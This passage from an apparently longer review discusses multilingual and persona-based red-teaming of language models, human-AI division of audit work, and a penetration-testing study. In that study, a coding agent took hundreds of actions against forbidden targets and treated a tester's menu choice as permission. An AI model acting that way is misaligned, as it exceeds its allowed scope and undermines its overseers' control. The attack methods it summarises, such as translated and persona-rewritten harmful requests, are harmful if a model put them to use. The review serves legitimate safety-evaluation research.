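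He names three results that would count against his argument. An automated attacker confined to an English-centred test list might find harms specific to a place as often as testers from that place do. The harms that English benchmarks miss might be spread randomly across languages and countries. Or incident reporting might pick up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

### Seventy-five requests in six languages

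To test the second possibility, Gaikwad machine-translated 100 requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent all six versions, including the English, to Llama 3.1 8B and used a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to label the replies. He then dropped 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model could recite song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba, so its failure to comply didn't show that it was being cautious.

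The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe replies in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 unsafe replies to 375 non-English prompts (9.3%).

Eight requests failed in Swahili but not in English, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. If each had been equally likely to fail in either language, all eight would fail only in Swahili about once in 256 tries. However, the rates are imprecise. On requests that come with background material, the Yoruba rate of 24% is based on six of 25 replies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11.5% to 43.4%.

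The judge is a bigger problem, because no speaker of these languages checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged 9% of the replies in the other languages and none of the English ones, that error would account for the whole result. Translation could also have distorted the prompts. Gaikwad found that keeping only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, but he did not check the judge in a similar way. He tested a single small model and calls the experiment an existence proof.

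The experiment also leaves part of his argument untested, because every harm in it was already on HarmBench's list and only the languages were new. The bookshop's owner already has a rule against naming the murderer, so she needs only a translator to test whether the chatbot does it in Korean. But she won't know to test whether it suggests chrysanthemums to go with a gift book in France until she learns that the flowers are associated with death there.

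### A missing language or a missing harm

There is stronger evidence that safety training works less well outside English. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, built MM-ART, a fully automated attacker that holds five-turn conversations. It writes each message in English, translates it for the target model and translates the reply back. Across six models, 40.9% of English conversations produced an unsafe reply, compared with 44.7% in Spanish and 71.1% in Japanese.

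Gaikwad cites the study's figure of an increase in failures of up to 195%. This compares the failure rate for a single turn in English (21%) with the rate for five turns in Japanese (62%), and excludes the two smallest models. Language accounts for only part of the increase, since switching to Japanese without adding turns raised the rate to 34%, and adding turns in English raised it to 36%.

In MM-ART, replacing human translations of a set of prompts with machine translations changed the success rate by less than five points, so bad translation probably doesn't explain Gaikwad's result. But his judge may have missed unsafe replies. Success rates in MM-ART were four to five times lower when Llama Guard 3 was the judge than when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, and the researchers' own reading suggested that Llama Guard 3 missed many real failures. Gaikwad used a version of the same classifier, so some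 of the English replies it passed may have been unsafe.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier project led by Google, in which 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 questions meant to expose faults. Abdullahi and colleagues took some of the English questions and had GPT-5 turn each into a policy of five to eight rules. Two other models wrote conversations that either kept or broke the rules, and the team used Google Translate to translate everything into African languages. The finished test covers ten of these languages and measures how well 15 models detect the violations, so it tests judges and filters rather than chatbots.

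DeepSeek 3.1, the best model when everything was in an African language, scored 80.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 98.4 in English. A larger version of Llama Guard 3 than the one Gaikwad used fell from 50.2 to 37.6, which is another reason to doubt his labels.

Several general-purpose models scored above 98 on English conversations about African situations when they were given the rules. The violations may have been obvious, since models were asked to write them. Even so, the models seem to have lacked the language rather than an understanding of the harm. Part of the fall in scores in the other languages may also come from translation. Four volunteers checked 20 examples each, in four of the languages, and the researchers relied on an automatic quality score for the rest.

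In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged replies from six models, including the one Gaikwad tested. The researchers wrote 228 of the 400 prompts because existing tests lacked Nigerian situations, such as political rumours on WhatsApp. Most models failed more often in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English, and GPT-4o Mini's failure rate was 23 points higher in Yoruba than in English.

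The native speakers also recorded whether each model had understood the prompt. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Nonsense replies are harmless, so a model that gives them gets a good safety score. An automated judge that only sorts replies into safe and unsafe would miss the model's failure to understand, and its safety score could get worse as its Yoruba improved.

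### Whether the tester's background matters

Gaikwad also cites Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that testers find the failures their background prepares them to expect. In *STAR*, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. A program wrote each person's instructions by combining a rule to break, a type of use, a level of aggression and sometimes a demographic group to target. People from the targeted group judged most of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, and outsiders judged some for comparison.

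Members of the targeted group considered the rule broken in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30% and its table 39%. Even the 39% looks wrong, because the table gives 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, which can't average 39%. The difference between members and outsiders was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

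However, the half of the attackers who belonged to the group they were told to target succeeded about as often as the others, and the difference was not significant. *STAR* therefore supports matching judges to the targeted group, but not the claim that testers from that group are better at provoking failures. It couldn't show whether these testers would think of new kinds of harm, because everyone worked from DeepMind's list of rules.

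IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest in which testers helped write the list of stereotypes to test for. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran the contest with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Before testing began, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, held workshops to identify the stereotypes that mattered most in their countries. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among the nine shared categories.

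The experts then questioned four models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them. They submitted 2,209 replies as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335. Only one message was needed to produce 86.1% of the accepted replies. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Another 308 people took part online and produced 1,887 accepted failures.

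Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the experts' accepted failures. The report doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, so this share can't be read as a failure rate, and IMDA acknowledges that the testers' own fluency influenced the split. The contest is better evidence that local people can add to a test list, though the addition was modest, since only 9.5% of the accepted failures fell under "other unique challenges" rather than familiar headings such as gender or religion.

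IMDA now wants to automate more of the work by using the contest's data to build benchmarks. Gaikwad recommends this order, in which people extend the list before software searches it. A second contest, in January 2026, tested whether AI applications leak private data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that what worked in English again did not always work in regional languages.

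### Models that propose harms

A capable model may be able to extend the test list. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the web for harms specific to each of ten countries. A second model screened the suggestions, and two native speakers per country ranked the remaining ones. This gave a list of 25 local kinds of harm for each country. One Korean example, which nobody would find by translating an English list, was fraud involving *jeonse*, a rental system in which tenants pay a very large deposit.

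This is the best evidence against Gaikwad's view that automation can't extend the list. He could answer that a model searching the web for Korean problems is no longer confined to an English-centred list, so his prediction still holds. But the prediction would then have little bearing on current tools, many of which can search. The native speakers only ranked and rejected the models' suggestions, so the study can't show what the models overlooked. People also fixed the five broad categories in advance. A fair test would have local experts and a model with web search draw up lists separately, and then have other local people decide which harms were real.

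Attack success rates also aren't consistently higher or lower in English than in other languages. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 63.8% of the time with the prompts for the United Arab Emirates, 40.4% with those for the United States and 33.8% with those for Türkiye. The prompts differ by country and some sets may be harder, but failure rates outside English evidently vary.

An automated attacker can also work from local records. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) used 9,815 fact-checking articles from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi. Software grouped the false claims into 501 recurring stories and wrote requests for social media posts based on them. Several models complied more than 80% of the time in every language and country tested. The method depends on fact-checkers having published enough, so Gaikwad's point about reporting applies here too.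 Even in the United States, the researchers found 2,633 articles in English but only 646 in Spanish.

### Models that play testers

Another way to broaden an automated attack is to have a model imitate different people. In the first version of *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as attacker, target and judge. The attacker rewrote HarmBench requests as a particular character might phrase them. Having it play a "historical revisionist" raised the attack's success rate from 11% to 28%. In a later version, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six target models.

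| Character the attacker played | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (higher means less repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| Expert attackers invented by a model | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Ordinary users invented by a model | 16.0% | 0.67 |

The expert characters made attacks more successful, while the ordinary ones made little difference. Invented users produced the most varied prompts, but the measure of variety counts repeated words, so it can't separate new kinds of harm from new wordings of old requests. Every prompt also began as a HarmBench request. The experiment shows that personas can improve testing for harms already on a list, but it wasn't designed to find harms missing from that list.

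The characters may not be much like the people they represent. Deng and colleagues concede that the characters can be "fairly stereotypical". They also had 11 professionals try the tool, and one observed that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. The participants still found the prompts useful for ideas, and all said the tool had taken their own characters in directions they wouldn't have thought of.

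### Blind spots that people share

Human testers leave gaps too, and different teams can leave the same ones. Weidinger and colleagues compared red-teaming conversations from *STAR*, Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They sorted the conversations into 20 groups by subject. Two groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about software and images, contained 44% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red-teaming ones.

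Some of this difference is unsurprising. *STAR*'s testers couldn't upload files and were told to look for particular harms, while a user may flag a reply just because the code doesn't run. But three teams with different instructions all paid little attention to subjects that produced many of the users' complaints. Weidinger and colleagues also note that most testers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities.

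Testers may also hold back. Deng and colleagues found that participants were more reluctant to pursue harmful requests when they wrote as "I" than when they invented a character. Researchers with local knowledge can still miss failures if they write their prompts in English first. Anyanwu and colleagues studied how models fail in Yoruba and Pidgin, but they wrote all 400 of their prompts in English and then translated them. An insult that depends on a Yoruba proverb or on the tone of a word would be hard to think of in English.

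## Audits divided between people and AI

People and attacking models miss different problems, so many auditors use both and have to decide how to divide the work. In one early approach, a language model invented tests and a person interpreted the results.

### A model that proposes tests

A tool called AdaTest had a language model write tests similar to those an auditor had saved, but auditors had little control over what it tested next. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues extended it into AdaTest++ in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023). AdaTest++ lets auditors describe the tests they want in their own words, for example by asking for sentences about friendship. It arranges the results in a tree of topics with the passes and failures for each, and auditors can mark a reply "not sure". The researchers also watched six experts on algorithmic bias at work and turned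 the experts' methods into fill-in-the-blank requests for less experienced users.

Six employees of a large technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in a Microsoft Azure model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. The first group saved an average of 28 failures each and the second an average of 20, and together these covered 26 topics.

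The Azure model labelled "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" as negative. It also labelled neutral news about female priests as negative. The bot got simple arithmetic wrong, invented restaurants in Seattle and replied that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

The language model wrote the tests that exposed 80% of the failures found in the Azure model and 64% of those found in the bot, but people supplied many of the ideas. One participant tested arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby. Another noticed that the Azure model treated explanations of a stigmatised situation as negative, and asked the language model for similar sentences about criminal records and religion.

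The participants also showed confirmation bias. Two who were collecting arithmetic mistakes didn't save the questions the bot got right, so their records couldn't show how often it failed. Another asked for sentences biased against Mormons but not for unbiased sentences about them. Without those, nobody could tell whether the Azure model was reacting to the bias or to the word "Mormons".

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people find more failures with AdaTest++ than they would alone. Participants found 0.83 failures a minute, within the range of 0.6 to 2 from an earlier study of AdaTest, although that study gave people a narrower task. GPT-3 both powered the bot being tested and suggested questions for it, so the suggestions may have left out subjects where GPT-3's knowledge was poor.

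### Six tasks in one audit

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divided a whole audit into six tasks.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of an attack | Software suggests some; the auditor picks one, edits it or writes another |
| Read the reply and decide what to try next | The auditor alone |
| Identify failures | Software flags them; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
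| Write the report | Software drafts it; the auditor edits it |
| Combine reports from many audits | Software alone |
| Decide which failures matter | Specialists at the company, without AI help |

The researchers chose this division by drawing on experience, after 15 consultations with three industry practitioners. They didn't measure which tasks auditors would prefer to keep.

One test of dividing the work between people and software involved 71 university students, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes attacking a simulated shopping assistant with the software's help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first. The average success rate was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 had no successes either way.

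Better attacks probably explain some of this increase, but the software may also have changed what the students counted as a success. Park and colleagues judged success by each student's own conclusion, which another language model extracted from the student's notes and report. When the drafting tool was available, students submitted 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. They also chose the same failure type as the software on 264 of the 275 attempts it flagged. Some students complained that it flagged harmless replies. The researchers suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved help, to separate better attacks from more lenient judging.

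The paper does not explain why students and software agreed on a type of failure for 264 attempts when only 51 attempts counted as successes. Perhaps many students recorded the failure they had been trying to cause rather than one they had seen.

With help, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. But the students as a group had already tried every kind on the researchers' list without help. The suggestions mainly led more people to try the rarer kinds, which is more useful to a company with three auditors than to one with seventy.

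Twenty-four students said the suggestions had led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined. But six described anchoring, in which an early example limits what a person thinks of next. One began writing attacks in the style of the suggestions after using a few of them. Another found the suggestions helpful when they had no idea of their own, but much less helpful when they did. Auditors could guard against anchoring by writing down a few attacks before seeing any suggestions, though the study didn't test this.

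### What each division can lose

In some audits, people find a failure and software produces variations of it. Microsoft divides the work in a similar way, with a tester choosing an objective before PyRIT takes over. But a program that starts from a known failure tends to find only similar ones.

Generated attacks seem to work better when people edit them. When 11 professionals tried the character-based tool from Deng and colleagues, those who edited the generated attacks more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more characters had fewer (−0.68). The sample is tiny, and writing characters left less time for editing in the half-hour session.

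When software finds the candidates and people confirm them, nobody reviews what the software missed, as with Dreadnode's agent. Reviewers may also stop judging for themselves, as the unedited drafts suggest. One student said they felt less connected to the reports written with AI and didn't spend much time thinking about them. But reading a model's verdict can help a reviewer who takes the time to examine the reasons given for it, as it did for the specialists who checked research claims. Hiding the verdict until reviewers have reached their own would also keep them judging for themselves, but it would take more work.

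An audit in which people choose the harms and software searches for them can miss any harm that nobody chose. The wording of the instructions also matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues adapted instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model. The model produced 100 attacks per version for each of five targets, or 22,500 in all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad risk, such as physical harm, or a very specific example of it than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. The researchers varied the risks systematically, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the effect of including examples or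 definitions. Even so, two companies could use the same attacker on the same model and get different success rates if their staff wrote different instructions.

Someone also has to check the auditing software. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, one of whom described the new role as "to manage the red teaming agents". The practitioners wanted to know when the attack strategies were last updated, and to replay successful attacks after a fix. Without these checks, a fall in failures could mean either that the model had improved or that the attacks had become outdated.

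### Security testers with and without a language model

A study from computer security gives clearer evidence of what people gain by working with a model. Penetration testers break into a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of a test network with a public-facing zone and three internal networks behind a firewall. The targets were ordinary servers, databases and business applications, so the results may not carry over to audits of language models.

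The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to work with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Random assignment avoids a problem with the hybrid attempts on Crucible, where users may have changed methods because they were stuck.

| | With a language model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
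| People with findings on the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested something off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Distinct findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Findings that the other group missed | 58 | 16 |

The assisted and unassisted groups shared 46 findings. Only the unassisted group made another 16, and experts rated 11 of those high or critical in severity. The highest individual score also came from someone working without a model. A company that had hired only assisted testers would have found more weaknesses overall but missed some serious ones.

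The assisted testers tended to take the same route. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal networks first got in through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in through a network gateway. None of the assisted testers did, and only one of them had the model try it, after giving it explicit guidance.

Testers could also give up too early because of the model's assessment. When the model reported that it had no options left, one tester asked for a broader search and eventually reached the internal networks. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. The same model working alone made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none on the internal networks. That was a single run, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

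Assistance also created more work for reviewers. Experts had to assess 411 claimed findings from the assisted group and 139 from the unassisted group. They rejected about a quarter of the first set and, judging by the averages, about a fifth of the second. The rejection rates were fairly close, but experts rejected about four times as many claims from the assisted group.

Human supervision did not keep the testing within permitted limits. The assisted group took 505 actions against forbidden targets and the unassisted group took 8. In one case the model proposed testing a forbidden network, the tester selected that option, and the model treated the choice as permission. Yu and colleagues recommend technical controls that block such actions.

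### Estimating what both groups missed

When two groups search the same system, comparing their findings can suggest how much both missed. Yu and colleagues did not estimate this, so the following calculation from their counts is only an illustration.

The assisted group made 46 of the 62 findings that the unassisted group made, or 74%. Suppose it also found 74% of everything there was to find. Its 104 findings would then be 74% of the total, which gives

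estimated total = 104 × 62 ÷ 46 ≈ 140

Together the groups made 58 + 16 + 46 = 120 findings, so about 20 would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches.

The calculation assumes that the groups searched independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups find the obvious weaknesses, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 200 weaknesses. Both groups find all 50 easy ones, and each independently finds one in five of the 150 hard ones. Each group then has 80 findings, and they share 56. The formula gives a total of about 114 instead of 200.

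The model's solo run suggests that 140 may be too low. People made 120 of the 128 findings in the study's full catalogue, so the other eight must have come from the model alone. People had also made the remaining 14 of the model's 22 findings. The same formula then gives 120 × 22 ÷ 14, or about 189. This figure isn't reliable either, because the model spent much of its time on one public-facing application where people may have done less testing. If two groups search different places, their findings overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

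Auditors who apply this method to language models must also decide when two failures are the same. In the shopping study, attacks with and without help both covered all eight types of failure. The formula would therefore give a total of eight and suggest complete coverage, but only because the researchers had fixed the list in advance. If every harmful reply counted as a separate failure, two teams would find almost none in common and the estimate would be very large.

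A useful estimate would need intermediate categories, such as "names the murderer when asked to rule out suspects", and someone to sort the failures without knowing which team found them. The teams also could not see each other's results or use the same source of suggestions. Even then, the estimate would leave out any harm that neither team would recognise as a failure.
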